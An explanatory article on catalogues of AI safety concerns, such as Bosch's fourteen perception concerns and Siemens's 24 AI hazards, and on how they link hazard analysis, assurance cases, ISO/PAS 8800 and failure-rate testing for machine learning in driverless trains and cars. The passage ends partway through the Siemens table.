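# Catalogues of AI safety concerns as a link between hazard analysis and assurance evidence for machine learning

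## Hazard analysis, assurance cases and the gap that machine learning opens

A catalogue of AI safety concerns is a structured list of ways in which machine learning, software that gets its behaviour from example data, can make a larger system unsafe. Typical entries are wrong labels in the training data and operating conditions that have changed since the data was collected. The lists come mostly from people who build cars and trains that use neural networks to process camera images. Engineers at Bosch have published one for automated driving, and a group around Siemens has worked through part of another for a driverless regional train. A catalogue links two older tools of safety engineering, hazard analysis and the assurance case. Hazard analysis is the systematic search for the harm a system could do and its causes, and an assurance case is an argument from evidence that the remaining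 risk is acceptable.

### Hazards and the search for their causes

A driverless train on an ordinary, unfenced line has to stop if somebody is standing on the track. The hazard is the train failing to stop, and the accident is the collision that may follow. In European rail law, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) defines a hazard as "a condition that could lead to an accident" and risk as a combination of how often harmful accidents happen and how severe the harm is. It defines safety as freedom from *unacceptable* risk, so nobody has to promise that the train will never hit anyone, but somebody has to decide how rare failures must be. The regulation counts a failure as "improbable" at no more than 10⁻⁷ per operating hour, or one in ten million hours, and as "highly improbable" at no more than 10⁻⁹ per operating hour.

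Engineers have several methods for finding how a hazard could arise. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with a system's components. Analysts list them, write down each way each one can fail, and trace the consequences. For example, ice on a train's camera lens could blank the picture, so that the software detects nobody and the train keeps its speed. The analysts then rank the failures, usually by severity and likelihood, and decide which ones need a countermeasure.

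A fault tree starts with an unwanted event and works down through the combinations of smaller events that could cause it, joined by ANDs and ORs. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) presents one for the obstacle detector of a low-speed freight train with no staff on board. The top event is a miss, in which the detector reports a clear track although an obstacle is there. The paper calls the miss the hazard, though for the train as a whole it is a cause of the hazard. The detector has two channels, one using a neural network and the other conventional image processing, and a voter that reports an obstacle if either channel does. A miss therefore requires both channels to fail at once or the voter to mishandle a disagreement. If each channel independently missed one obstacle in a thousand, both would miss about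 one in a million. But fog can obscure the view of both cameras, so the paper also proposes a statistical test of whether the channels are independent.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, looks for accidents that can happen even when every part works properly. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent and draw the system, including its people, as controllers and the things they control. They then ask when each control action would be unsafe: if it is missing, comes when it shouldn't, comes too early or too late, or stops too soon. Finally, they look for scenarios that would lead to these unsafe actions. On the train, they might find that with no component broken, a remote supervisor overrides the brakes while a person is on the track, after weeks of false alarms over plastic bags. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI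 Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, count Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes among failures that came at least partly from interactions among a system's parts.

All these methods rely on experience of how things go wrong. HAZOP, an older technique, gives the analyst prompts, such as what happens if an output is late, wrong or absent. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that AI will need new prompts, such as "is a lie" or "is biased". A catalogue of safety concerns provides similar prompts about the causes of a learned component's bad output.

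### The assurance case

Engineers have to find and reduce hazards, and they also have to convince somebody else, often a regulator, that the result is good enough. Following the international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-1, *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) defines an assurance case as a "reasoned, auditable artefact" that supports a top-level claim with systematic argument, evidence and explicit assumptions. Engineers also call an assurance case a safety case when its top-level claim is about safety.

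Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote a set of argument templates for the British defence laboratory Dstl, give plain meanings to the parts. A claim is an assertion about some property of the system. Evidence is factual, such as a test result, and the argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. An assumption is a claim that the authors of the case assert without justifying it. A small invented case for the train could go like this:

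- **Top claim:** on this line, at up to 120 km/h, the train fails to stop for a person on the track less than once in ten million operating hours.
- **Claim 1:** the detector reports the person while there is still room to brake. *Evidence:* results on test images and from trial runs.
- **Claim 2:** the control unit applies the brakes whenever the detector reports somebody. *Evidence:* verification of the control software.
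- **Claim 3:** the brakes stop the train within the detector's range. *Evidence:* braking trials with a full load.
- **Assumptions:** the rails are no more slippery than in the trials, and nobody steps onto the track inside the braking distance.
- **Argument:** if the detector, the control unit and the brakes all do their part, the train stops, and the rates at which they fail add up to less than the figure in the top claim.

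A reviewer then looks for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. For example, "All the test images date from summer" would be a defeater for Claim 1.

The difficulty with machine learning lies in Claim 1. Gleirscher and colleagues think engineers can specify, verify and certify the train's reaction to a reported obstacle with conventional methods, under existing rail standards. But those standards have no provision for functions like the detector, whose behaviour depends on training.

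### Where the usual route breaks

Engineers of conventional software have an established way to get from hazards to evidence. As Bloomfield and Rushby describe it, they turn the hazards into requirements on what the system must do in the world, turn the requirements into a specification of how it will behave, and build the system to that specification. Then they check that the specification meets the requirements, that the implementation meets the specification, and that anything else in the implementation does no unacceptable harm.

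A trained network has hardly any specification to check it against. Its developers choose the data and the architecture, and training sets the parameters that determine what it does. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) points out that ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, assumes that somebody has completely specified a component's safety requirements. A training set is no substitute for such a specification because it covers only the examples in it, not a potentially infinite set of cases.

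The missing specification for "detect a pedestrian in the road" would have to state what counts as a pedestrian, at what distance, how much of the body may be hidden, and how many misclassifications in a row the system can tolerate before it does something unsafe (Burton, 2022, *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*). Parts of such a specification can be written. In an example from *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), the requirement to identify pedestrians becomes a requirement on bounding boxes, the rectangles that a detector draws around what it finds. No box may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest one that contains the whole pedestrian. An engineer can test this requirement, but a detector that drew no box at all would also pass. Other requirements are therefore needed, and it is hard to know when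 the set is complete.

Another option is to use the human driver's performance as the standard. EU rail law permits a simplified approval when a vision system has functions and interfaces similar to those of the driver it replaces. But hardly anyone had published measurements of how well drivers detect obstacles, according to Tagiew and Balaji (2025) in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*. They provide 711 measurements from controlled experiments, with reaction times and distances to the obstacle. These help to specify how soon a detector should react, but are much less useful for specifying everything that a driver would count as a person on the track.

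The surroundings are also hard to specify. Engineers call the conditions a system is designed for its operational design domain (ODD), which covers the types of road or line, the weather, the time of day and the traffic. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) argues that such a description can only ever be coarse. One can list the lanes, signs and road users at an intersection, then add lighting, weather, colours and textures, but the combinations become practically endless long before the description reaches individual pixels. The world also changes. The paper gives the example of electric scooters, which were missing from many detection datasets when they appeared on the streets, so a network would generally have classified their riders as pedestrians.

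Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019), in *Mind the Gaps*, call the result the semantic gap, meaning the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its explicit specification covers. They trace it to the complexity of the environment, the complexity of the system itself, and the handover of decisions that used to need human judgement. A machine learning system can learn what nobody manages to write down, but in their view this only moves the problem, because somebody now has to show that the learned behaviour matches the intention. That behaviour can be inconsistent. For example, a network may give an object an 83% probability of being a pedestrian in one video frame, then 26% in the next, with 67% for a road sign, even though the two frames look the same to a human.

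Incidents on American streets have shown this gap. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists automated vehicles that got stuck in fresh concrete, hit a pedestrian in a complex situation, or failed to clear the way for emergency vehicles. Developers usually respond by adding a function for the specific case, such as one that recognises sirens, but this leaves the long tail of other rare situations unaddressed.

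### Why testing alone does not close it

If nobody can write the specification, the finished system can still be tested from the outside and its failures counted, but showing a very low failure rate this way takes a very long time. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that after *n* hours of testing without a failure, and with no other information, the chance of another *n* hours without one is about fifty-fifty. To support a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, roughly the target for catastrophic failures in aviation, the test would have to last about 10⁹ hours, or 115,000 years. Gleirscher and colleagues set a less strict target of 10⁻⁷ for their freight train. By the same rule, testing to that target would take one train about 1,100 years, or a thousand trains running day and night a little over one year. Even these times are optimistic, because the hours have to be a fair sample of real operation, no failure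 may occur in them, and retraining the network puts the earlier hours in doubt.

Getting a fair sample is a separate problem, which Burton states formally. Ideally, A(*i*) ⇒ G(*i*, M(*i*)) for every input *i*, meaning that whenever the assumptions A about the surroundings hold, the system's output M(*i*) satisfies the guarantee G. Nobody can prove this for all inputs. The practical version requires the guarantee to hold with at least some minimum probability, with each input weighted by how often it occurs in operation. Nobody knows those weights for an open environment, so the measured failure rate treats every test input as equally likely. Suppose a detector misses one person in 10,000 in clear weather and one in 100 in fog. If fog makes up 1% of the test images, the measured rate is about 2 in 10,000. On a line where fog makes up 5% of the cases, the true rate is about 6 in 10,000.

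Gleirscher and colleagues agree that naive sampling needs too many images, so they first sort the pictures that the network classifies as obstacles into groups, using a mathematical description of its layers. They then draw test pictures at random from a large database until every group has come up at least once, which mathematicians know as the coupon collector's problem. If a substantial number of pictures fit no group, the developers retrain the network on more examples and start again. For a system with three two-channel detectors and a further voter, using cameras alone, they calculate a rate of misses below 10⁻⁷ per hour, on assumptions they consider "not unreasonable". This is a serious answer to the sample-size problem, but it depends heavily on the database, because the test cannot include a kind of obstacle that nobody has photographed.

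Regulators certify airliners at 10⁻⁹ because the engineers don't rely on tests alone. They also study the design until they are confident that it contains few or no faults. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that with 95% confidence of that kind, *n* hours without a failure support a prediction of about 10*n* more. They consider such confidence out of reach for neural networks at present, and would rather surround the network with simpler guards that monitor it. But they concede that a guard for a vehicle often needs machine learning to perceive the surroundings, so the guard has the same problem. The catalogues come from people who search the learned component itself for known kinds of weakness and gather evidence on each.

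### From a safety concern to hazardous behaviour

Functional safety, as ISO 26262 defines it, deals with malfunctions such as hardware faults and programming errors. But a network that overlooks a crouching person has not malfunctioned, because it is running exactly as built. ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers this kind of danger with a model of cause and effect. Abrecht and colleagues, all Bosch engineers, start from that model.

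In that model, a component has a functional insufficiency, a latent weakness that exists without any fault. A triggering condition, which is some circumstance in operation, activates it. The component then produces a wrong or missing output, called an output insufficiency, which may contribute to hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle. The Bosch engineers place the safety concern at the start of this chain, as the source of the functional insufficiency. The road-sign example below is theirs, and the railway example is an invented parallel.

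| Link | Unfamiliar stop sign | Person on the track |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety concern | The training data held no similar signs | Few training images show people crouching |
| Functional insufficiency | The network generalises poorly to such signs | The network responds weakly to low, compact figures |
| Triggering condition | Such a sign comes into view | A track worker crouches between the rails |
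| Output insufficiency | The network does not recognise the sign correctly | The detector reports a clear track |
| Hazardous behaviour | The car does not stop | The train does not brake |

Any step in the chain can fail to lead to the next. If the network mistakes the new sign for a different one that also requires a stop, the car still stops and nobody notices the error. On the train, the second channel may detect the worker.

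Abrecht and colleagues object to working on wrong outputs directly, without asking where they come from, because the same wrong output can have different sources. A car may miss a stop sign because the sign is unlike those in the training data, or because somebody has put a specially designed patch in the scene. The patch exploits brittleness, the tendency of a network to change its answer after a small change in the input. Monitoring for unfamiliar data could help with the new sign, while developers might counter the patch by training on manipulated images or combining the camera with other sensors. Concerns are worth putting into a reusable list because they also carry over from one project to the next, while remedies usually need adapting to the particular system.

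Schnitzer and colleagues define the term a little more broadly, as "AI-specific, underlying issues that may negatively impact the safety of a system". Their examples include lack of explainability, which is hard to place in the causal chain because it makes it harder to find out that a network will overlook a person but doesn't cause the network to do so. The broader definition is more useful for an assurance case, since weak evidence can undermine a claim just as a wrong output can.

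A catalogue then gives the case for the detector a new line of argument:

1. The developers have dealt with every concern in the catalogue that applies to their system.
2. The catalogue is complete, so no relevant concern is missing from it.
3. Therefore the AI part of the system is acceptable.

"Acceptable" has a limited meaning here. Schnitzer and colleagues say that dealing with the concerns yields no estimate of the probability of harm, so this argument needs other evidence to support the 10⁻⁷ in the train's top claim. The developers can still take the listed concerns one at a time, set a criterion for each and collect evidence on whether it is met, but it is harder to show that the list is complete.

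## Bosch's list for driving perception, from nine concerns to fourteen

Bosch engineers have published their list of safety concerns twice. In *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020) named nine concerns about the deep neural networks that recognise objects in a car's camera images. They thought most earlier papers were too general and wanted a list at a "deeply technical level". They defined a concern as something that either directly causes a functional insufficiency or makes the network so opaque that its safety is hard to assess.

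Stephanie Abrecht, Shervin Raafatnia and colleagues revised the list to fourteen concerns in a 2023 preprint and a 2024 journal article. Abrecht and Raafatnia had also worked on the original list. The new list groups the concerns into four categories by where they come from, so that a company can see which of its teams should deal with each. Concerns about the open world and evaluation affect every component of an automated car, while concerns about data and the network are specific to deep learning.

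| Category | Concern in the revised list | Counterpart in the 2020 list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open-world context | Highly limited specifiability of the ODD | Data distribution is not a good approximation of the real world |
| Open-world context | Insufficient coverage of the open-world ODD | Data distribution is not a good approximation of the real world |
| Open-world context | Distributional shift over time | Distributional shift over time |
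| Data and data set preparation | Leakage in the development cycle | Inadequate separation of test and training data |
| Data and data set preparation | Insufficient labelling quality | Dependence on labelling quality |
| Data and data set preparation | Susceptibility to data biases | Data distribution is not a good approximation of the real world |
| Data and data set preparation | Domain mismatch | Data distribution is not a good approximation of the real world |
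| Network characteristics | Idiosyncrasies of the model building process | None |
| Network characteristics | Uncertainty quantification challenges | Unreliable confidence information |
| Network characteristics | Brittleness | Brittleness |
| Network characteristics | Incomprehensibility | Incomprehensible behaviour |
| Analysis and evaluation | Misalignment of intention, specification and implementation | None |
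| Analysis and evaluation | Safety-agnostic performance evaluation | Insufficient consideration of safety in metrics |
| Analysis and evaluation | Unknown predictions for rare cases in the long tail | Unknown behaviour in rare critical situations |

### The open world

A description of the ODD is far less detailed than an image, so it cannot specify exactly what the training images should contain. Abrecht and colleagues would use the description to plan where and when to record. Engineers would then record at many real intersections in varied conditions, instead of on a test track, so that the images include details nobody thought to list.

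Even a good plan yields a finite and uneven sample. A detector trained on ten thousand delivery vans and three horse-drawn carriages will probably be worse at detecting carriages. Insufficient coverage matters because a rare event with severe consequences can add as much risk as a frequent mild one. It matters most when the distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of unusual events falls off too slowly for engineers to neglect them.

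Over time, the training sample also becomes less representative of the images that reach the network, because carmakers bring out new models, fashions change, the seasons alter the look of a street, and the camera wears out. Willers and colleagues point out that the world would keep changing even if the algorithm were perfect, so the countermeasure has to last as long as the product does.

### Data and data set preparation

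Developers keep some images out of training so that they can test the network on them later. Leakage spoils this test by letting information about the test images influence development. If somebody cuts a video into frames and shuffles them before dividing them into sets, nearly every test image has a near-duplicate in the training set, and the network scores well on pictures it has practically seen before. The Cityscapes data set of street scenes avoids this because each city appears in only one of the sets. Information also leaks when developers try one version of a network after another on the same test images and keep the best.

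Poor labels can damage both training and testing. If annotators regularly leave out pedestrians who are half hidden by parked cars, the network learns to ignore such people. If the same annotators labelled the test images, the test counts each omission as correct. Labelling cannot be perfect, because annotators follow instructions that other people wrote. However, a little noise in the training labels can help a network generalise.

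Data biases can arise because some kinds of road user are rarer than others. Wheelchair users, for example, appear in fewer pictures than walking pedestrians. Developers can deliberately bias the data by adding more pictures of wheelchair users, but this may change how well the network detects everyone else. Abrecht and colleagues treat data bias mainly as a problem of generalisation, but they also want developers to check that the system does not systematically disadvantage any group of people. Separate test results for each group would help with that check.

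Domain mismatch arises when the development images differ in kind from those the car will process. They may come from a different camera, another region or a simulator. If the test images have the same mismatch as the training images, the measured performance will also be wrong for real driving. A mixture of cameras can still be useful, because it adds variety to the training data and lets developers measure in testing how robust the network is to a change of sensor.

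### Network characteristics

Training normally minimises the average penalty over *N* examples, (1/*N*) Σ *L*(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ), where *f*(*x*ᵢ) is the network's answer for image *x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ is the right answer, and *L* is the penalty for the difference. This average weights every example equally, whereas safety engineers usually calculate risk as exposure times severity. The average already reflects exposure, because common situations supply more of the examples, but not severity. Developers have to add that, for instance by multiplying each term by a severity weight *w*ᵢ.

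Cross-entropy, the usual loss function for classification, does not account for how dangerous a mistake is, so it gives no special weight to mistaking a person for road, which is much worse than mistaking a bus for a truck. Abrecht and colleagues call the side effects of such design choices "idiosyncrasies of the model building process". Safety measures can have side effects too. For example, training on manipulated images makes a network harder to fool but may make it perform worse on ordinary images.

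A car could slow down or rely more on its other sensors when the vision network is unsure, but only if the network's confidence values are reliable, and often they aren't. Many networks produce these values with the softmax function, which divides 100% among the classes the network knows. If those classes are car, truck and pedestrian, the network has to classify a loose horse as one of them, and may do so with very high confidence. Willers and colleagues cite a proof that one common type of network can be arbitrarily confident about inputs far from its training data. Uncertainty also has different sources, which need different methods. It can come from an ambiguous image, as with motion blur, or from a gap in what the network has learned, as when the training data lacks similar images.

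Brittleness can come from light, rain, sensor noise or an attacker. In one experiment, researchers pasted a guitar onto a picture of a monkey, and the network detected a person. An attacker who puts a sticker on a road sign can affect every passing car without hacking any of them, so Willers and colleagues take this more seriously than attacks on the image data inside a car. Brittleness also makes detections flicker from one video frame to the next, which leaves little usable data for the software that tracks a pedestrian's movement.

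Suppose a car's neural network misses a cyclist at dusk. In conventional software an engineer could trace the failure to a rule, but the features a network learns mean little to a person, so the engineer can't easily tell whether the low light, the cyclist's jacket or the hedge behind him was responsible. This incomprehensibility also makes fault trees harder to build, because the analyst doesn't know which causes to put under "the network misses the cyclist".

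### Analysis and evaluation

What people want from a network, what they specify and what training produces can all differ. Two networks may therefore achieve the same test score but have completely different weaknesses. For example, one pedestrian detector could be poor at detecting children and another at detecting people under umbrellas. Both would pass a specification that sets only an overall score.

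Ordinary test scores are averages that ignore the driving task. Willers and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 30 km/h that overlooks a pedestrian 500 metres away. This error is very unlikely to endanger anyone, but common metrics count it the same as missing a pedestrian directly in front of the car. Abrecht and colleagues add that a correct answer that comes too late may be as bad as a wrong one.

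Another concern is rare cases, such as a very unusual car, for which nobody knows what the network will predict. Test results apply to real driving only if the test images are a representative sample of what the vehicle will encounter, and adding rare cases skews that sample. A separate test set for rare cases avoids this problem, but developers still have to guess what belongs in it, because a scene that looks ordinary to a person may be unusual at the level of pixels.

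### One missed sign

Abrecht and colleagues illustrate the causal chain with a stop sign unlike any in the training data. The network misses the sign, and the car drives on. A concern makes such an error more likely but not certain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet of cars meets such signs 1,000 times and the network reads them correctly 700 times. In 60 of the 300 errors, the network mistakes the sign for another that also requires a stop, so the car stops. In the other 240, the car drives on unless a map or another sensor corrects the network. A test that only checks whether cars stop would count the 60 errors as successes. But the same weakness caused them, and with a slightly different sign the car might not stop, so developers need to test the network separately from the car.

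ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they can lead to hazardous behaviour. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) describes the four resulting areas. Until somebody notices the new sign, the case where the car drives on is an unknown hazardous scenario, and the case where it misreads the sign but still stops is an unknown harmless one. Monitoring for unfamiliar images during operation could reveal both, and the developers could then train the network on similar signs.

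### What the engineers changed

Six of the nine original concerns are unchanged apart from some rewording. One became four, two were expanded, and two of the fourteen are new. Abrecht and colleagues attribute the revision to feedback from engineers and safety experts, but explain only some of the changes individually.

They split the entry on data that represents the real world poorly. Its 2020 description already mentioned biased data, differences in how cameras are mounted on the car, and the impossibility of listing every influence on an image. The split therefore added few new problems, but it gave each problem its own heading. This matters because, before the split, a team that had collected plenty of varied images could have considered the whole entry settled without checking a new camera position.

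The 2020 entry on confidence values already named ambiguous images and inadequate training data as sources of uncertainty. The revision adds that these sources must be measured in different ways, and that a network's uncertainty estimates can be wrong for the same reasons as its other predictions. The entry on metrics changed more. In 2020 Willers and colleagues worried that counting irrelevant misses, like the pedestrian at 500 metres, would make a network look less safe than it was. The revision keeps this concern and adds that a test set full of large, unobstructed objects does not reliably show how a network performs on the road. This second error is more dangerous because it can make a poor detector look good.

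The new entry on model building corrects an omission. The original list treated training as a black box, but choices made during training rest on assumptions that someone should check, such as whether artificially altered training images are still realistic. The case for the other new entry, misalignment, was weaker, since Abrecht and colleagues admit that intentions and requirements could be left to the systems engineers. They included it because training implements a network's specification only implicitly, so the systems, safety and machine learning engineers have to work on it together.

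The first list thus covered data and the finished network fairly well, but was weak on the decisions people make in between. Practitioners found the gaps by discussing the list, which is a reasonable way to improve it but does not show when it is complete. Engineers from another company might well have asked for a fifteenth concern.

The revision also narrowed the definition of a safety concern, which Abrecht and colleagues now define only as the source of a functional insufficiency. Several of their entries fit this definition badly. Leaked test images, for example, usually don't cause the network to miss a sign, but they make it harder to find out that it will. The two-part definition of 2020 suits the new list better.

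### Problems apart from mitigations

The 2020 paper proposed ten mitigation approaches alongside its nine concerns, but the revision omits them and focuses on the concerns. One reason is that concerns and mitigations do not match one to one. Willers and colleagues' table matching them contains 24 links. Reliable confidence information helps with five of the nine concerns, and brittleness alone requires five approaches. A list organised by mitigation would split brittleness across five entries, making it hard to see whether the five together were enough.

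Remedies also go out of date faster than problems. Willers and colleagues name three kinds of defence against manipulated images. All three looked good at first, but other researchers soon broke them. Brittleness, the problem they were meant to address, is in both versions of the list. An engineer who had recorded only which defence to apply, and not the problem, would have had to start again.

Separating concerns from mitigations gains little for some entries, because the mitigation just restates the concern as an instruction. For example, the 2020 paper recommends labelling guidelines to address poor labels, and metrics that consider safety to address metrics that ignore it. Uncertainty quantification doesn't fit neatly into either category, since its entry describes a mitigation that fails. An unreliable confidence value disables a safeguard that could have limited the damage when a network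 overlooks a cyclist, but it doesn't cause the network to overlook the cyclist.

A bigger difficulty is that mitigations create new concerns. Simulated images can improve coverage but also introduce a domain mismatch. Extra pictures of wheelchair users can change how the model detects other people. Developers will miss these side effects if they go through the list only once, choosing a remedy for each entry, so they need to go through it again with the remedies in place.

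The list also doesn't specify how much mitigation is enough. Willers and colleagues say this is an unsolved question, and one of their measures illustrates the difficulty. To check a network's confidence values, engineers sort its predictions into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers. The average gap is the expected calibration error. Suppose 100 detections have a confidence of 85% and 95 of them are right, while another 100 have a confidence of 95% and only 85 are right. The error is ten percentage points if the two groups are in separate bins, but zero if they share a bin, because the average confidence and the accuracy are then both 90%. A threshold for this error therefore means little unless the bins are also fixed.

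### Overlapping entries

Abrecht and colleagues accept that their concerns overlap, but argue that this does no harm because a mitigation that works on the overlap helps with all the concerns involved. For example, software that detects drifting data helps with both distributional shift over time and domain mismatch. They list the two separately because developers can control the camera but not how the world changes.

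The unfamiliar stop sign is a good test of this view. It is a case of insufficient coverage if the developers never recorded such a sign, domain mismatch if it is common in a country they didn't visit, and shift over time if the authorities introduced it after the developers trained the network. Each diagnosis leads to different work, such as more recording, recording abroad or monitoring after release. The overlap probably helps engineers who use the list to search for problems, since they may find the sign under one heading after missing it under another.

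Overlap is riskier when developers use the list to show that they have finished. A drift detector provides evidence about unfamiliar images during operation, but it doesn't show that the developers visited enough countries before release. An assurance case that cites the detector under both headings could look better supported than it is. Overlap also makes the number of entries a poor guide to how much a list covers, especially when comparing lists from different groups.

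### What the list leaves out

The fourteen concerns apply to a rather narrow class of systems. The networks must learn from labelled examples, or by related methods that generate some of the training signal from the data itself. They must also make detailed predictions about a scene, such as where each object is, rather than just assign one label to a whole image. Abrecht and colleagues assume that the system does not change substantially, for instance by gaining a new type of sensor, and that people use it as intended, which excludes using a motorway system on a mountain road.

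They also exclude networks with feedback loops. A network that steers the car changes the next image it receives, which an object detector normally does not, and a small error can carry the car into situations missing from the network's training data. End-to-end driving, in which one network handles everything from the camera image to the car's movement, therefore raises further concerns.

*Output Type Before Quality* (2026) reports an experiment on 1,996 real driving clips with a vision-language-action model, a type of network that turns images and text into actions. The Bosch list can serve as a starting point for the part of such a system that perceives the road, but it has no entries on planning or on how errors build up over time.

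### How the idea entered ISO/PAS 8800

Willers and colleagues hoped that standards bodies would gather experience and agree on thresholds. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) took up the wider subject of safety and AI in road vehicles, and presented its work to a United Nations group on vehicle regulation in September 2021 (ISO, 2021). That work led to *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO, 2024), a publicly available specification (PAS) known as ISO/PAS 8800.

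The specification covers AI in all series-production road vehicles except mopeds, so its scope is much wider than perception. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies it to software that estimates a car battery's charge. The specification extends ISO 26262 for malfunctions and ISO 21448 for functional insufficiencies, and it leaves hazard analysis to those and other vehicle-level standards. Developers therefore start with safety requirements already assigned to the AI system.

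Its causal chain closely resembles the one the Bosch engineers use. According to the clause that *Output Type Before Quality* quotes, a triggering condition activates a fault or a functional insufficiency, causing an "AI error" that can spread through the AI system. The chain also includes faults because the specification covers malfunctions too. In slides on the specification, the vendor Jama Software (2025) traces functional insufficiencies to data issues, such as a poor collection strategy, and to design issues, such as how developers optimise the model. These causes roughly match Bosch's categories of data and network characteristics.

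The specification requires developers to identify the errors, faults and insufficiencies in their own system, which is difficult when they cannot understand the network. In one example in *Output Type Before Quality*, a change in brightness caused a failure. The researchers used SHAP, which ranks features by their influence on a result, and brightness came eighth, below features of the scenario and the planned path. Even a better ranking would not provide the chain from cause to error that the analysis needs.

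ISO concedes that "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" that would ensure an acceptably low risk, because the uses of AI vary too much and the technology changes too quickly. Each project therefore has to write its own assurance argument. The specification gives guidance on the categories of evidence, on balancing numerical targets with qualitative reasoning, and on evaluating the finished argument. An annex contains an example, which ISO presents in the 2024 draft as a pattern for supervised learning, with marked points where developers justify their confidence in an assumption, an inference or a piece of evidence.

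*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes a life cycle that begins with the assurance argument and the safety requirements, before anyone prepares data or trains a model. A worked case from the British standards body, BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025), follows an object detector through several of these phases, though it does not address every requirement.

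ISO therefore largely leaves each project to decide how much is enough. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that the specification assumes an earlier step has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. It argues that existing standards do not provide this step for cars that drive themselves but may ask a person to take over. If so, developers can follow ISO/PAS 8800 carefully and still have no justified target for their detector.

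Abrecht and colleagues say that safety concerns inspired the specification, but the evidence is suggestive but incomplete. ISO's draft has headings on distributional shift, confidence calibration and "alignment of intention", all close to entries on the Bosch list. But no heading in the published table of contents uses the term "safety concern", and ISO names annexes of two other standards as sources of its concepts. Even if ISO borrowed topics from Bosch, it did not keep the strict separation of problems from remedies. For example, one heading is "Distributional shift and its mitigation".

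Later papers also find gaps in the specification. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) considers the specification the most comprehensive guidance on risks specific to machine learning, but concludes that the existing standards together do not fully cover the limitations of neural networks. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds the specification incomplete for large language models in vehicles, with only a few short sections on value alignment, the match between a model's behaviour and what people want from it.

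ISO marked the specification for revision on 10 February 2026. In March it dropped a proposal for a separate part with general requirements, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*. Two companion projects began on 2 June, according to the register of DIN, the German standards institute. One, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, is for a report on putting the specification into practice. The other, *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, is for a report on measurement, where developers would most need the agreed thresholds that Willers and colleagues asked for in 2020.

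## Siemens's list of 24 AI hazards, tried on a power-grid fault detector

The Bosch list covers one kind of network in one kind of vehicle. *AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023), written by engineers at Siemens, presents 24 "AI hazards" intended for machine learning in any industry, and a process for dealing with them during development. The engineers tried both on a neural network for detecting dangerous faults in a power grid.

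"Hazard" is a confusing word for the entries. In a power grid, a damaged line that stays live is a hazard in the ordinary sense, because it can start a wildfire. An AI hazard is an earlier cause, such as a batch of wrong labels on the recordings used to train the network to recognise damaged lines. Schnitzer and colleagues define AI hazards as the underlying causes of a system's inability to keep up its "intended functionality", an idea they adapt from ISO 21448. Bosch's safety concerns are the same kind of thing, and "safety concern" is the clearer name. Schnitzer and colleagues also call AI hazards potential sources of harm, which adds to the confusion because that is the standard definition of an ordinary hazard. An engineer who took this literally might enter both "wrong labels" and "line stays live" in a hazard log and count one danger twice.

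Intended functionality can include more than safety. For example, a tool that screens job applications should not discriminate by gender. If it does, it isn't working as intended, even if nobody gets hurt. This is why the list has separate entries on discrimination and privacy.

### A list on the model of machinery safety

The idea of a ready-made list comes from classical safety engineering. In a preliminary hazard analysis, analysts start from a list of significant hazards typical of the kind of system they are designing and work out which apply. Schnitzer and colleagues wanted an equivalent for AI. Their example of an existing list is Annex I of the EU's Machinery Directive, which lists hazards for a whole sector, such as moving parts and extreme temperatures.

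The comparison is limited because a machine builder can usually see whether a machine has moving parts, but finding out whether a data set represents real operation takes an investigation. A list of safety concerns therefore needs a procedure to go with it.

Schnitzer and colleagues compiled the 24 entries from 21 publications on subjects including safety, ethics, security and data management. Eight entries draw on Bosch's 2020 list, and seven draw on an ISO/IEC technical report on functional safety and AI. Two entries each have a single source. The paper gives no search terms or criteria for choosing sources, so another group could not repeat the search.

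Schnitzer and colleagues compiled the list around the needs of the power-grid project, and they say it mainly covers deep neural networks. The paper describes the list as covering concerns that "may occur in any scenario", but this was more of an aim than a result. They call it an initial list and plan to extend it.

The table below lists all 24 hazards in order of the earliest stage at which each arises. The stages are (1) scoping, (2) data collection and preparation, (3) modelling, (4) evaluation and deployment, and (5) monitoring and maintenance.

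| Stages | Safety concern | Mode | Level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2, 4, 5 | Inadequate specification of the ODD | Procedural | Application |
| 1, 4, 5 | Inappropriate degree of automation | Procedural | Application |
| 1, 3, 4, 5 | Inadequate planning of performance requirements | Procedural | System |
| 1, 2, 3 | Insufficient development documentation | Procedural | System |
| 1, 4, 5 | Inappropriate degree of transparency to end users | Procedural | Application |
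| 1, 4, 5 | Missing requirements for the hardware | Procedural | Application |
| 1, 3 | Poor model design choices | Procedural | System |
| 2 | Choice of an untrustworthy data source | Procedural | System |
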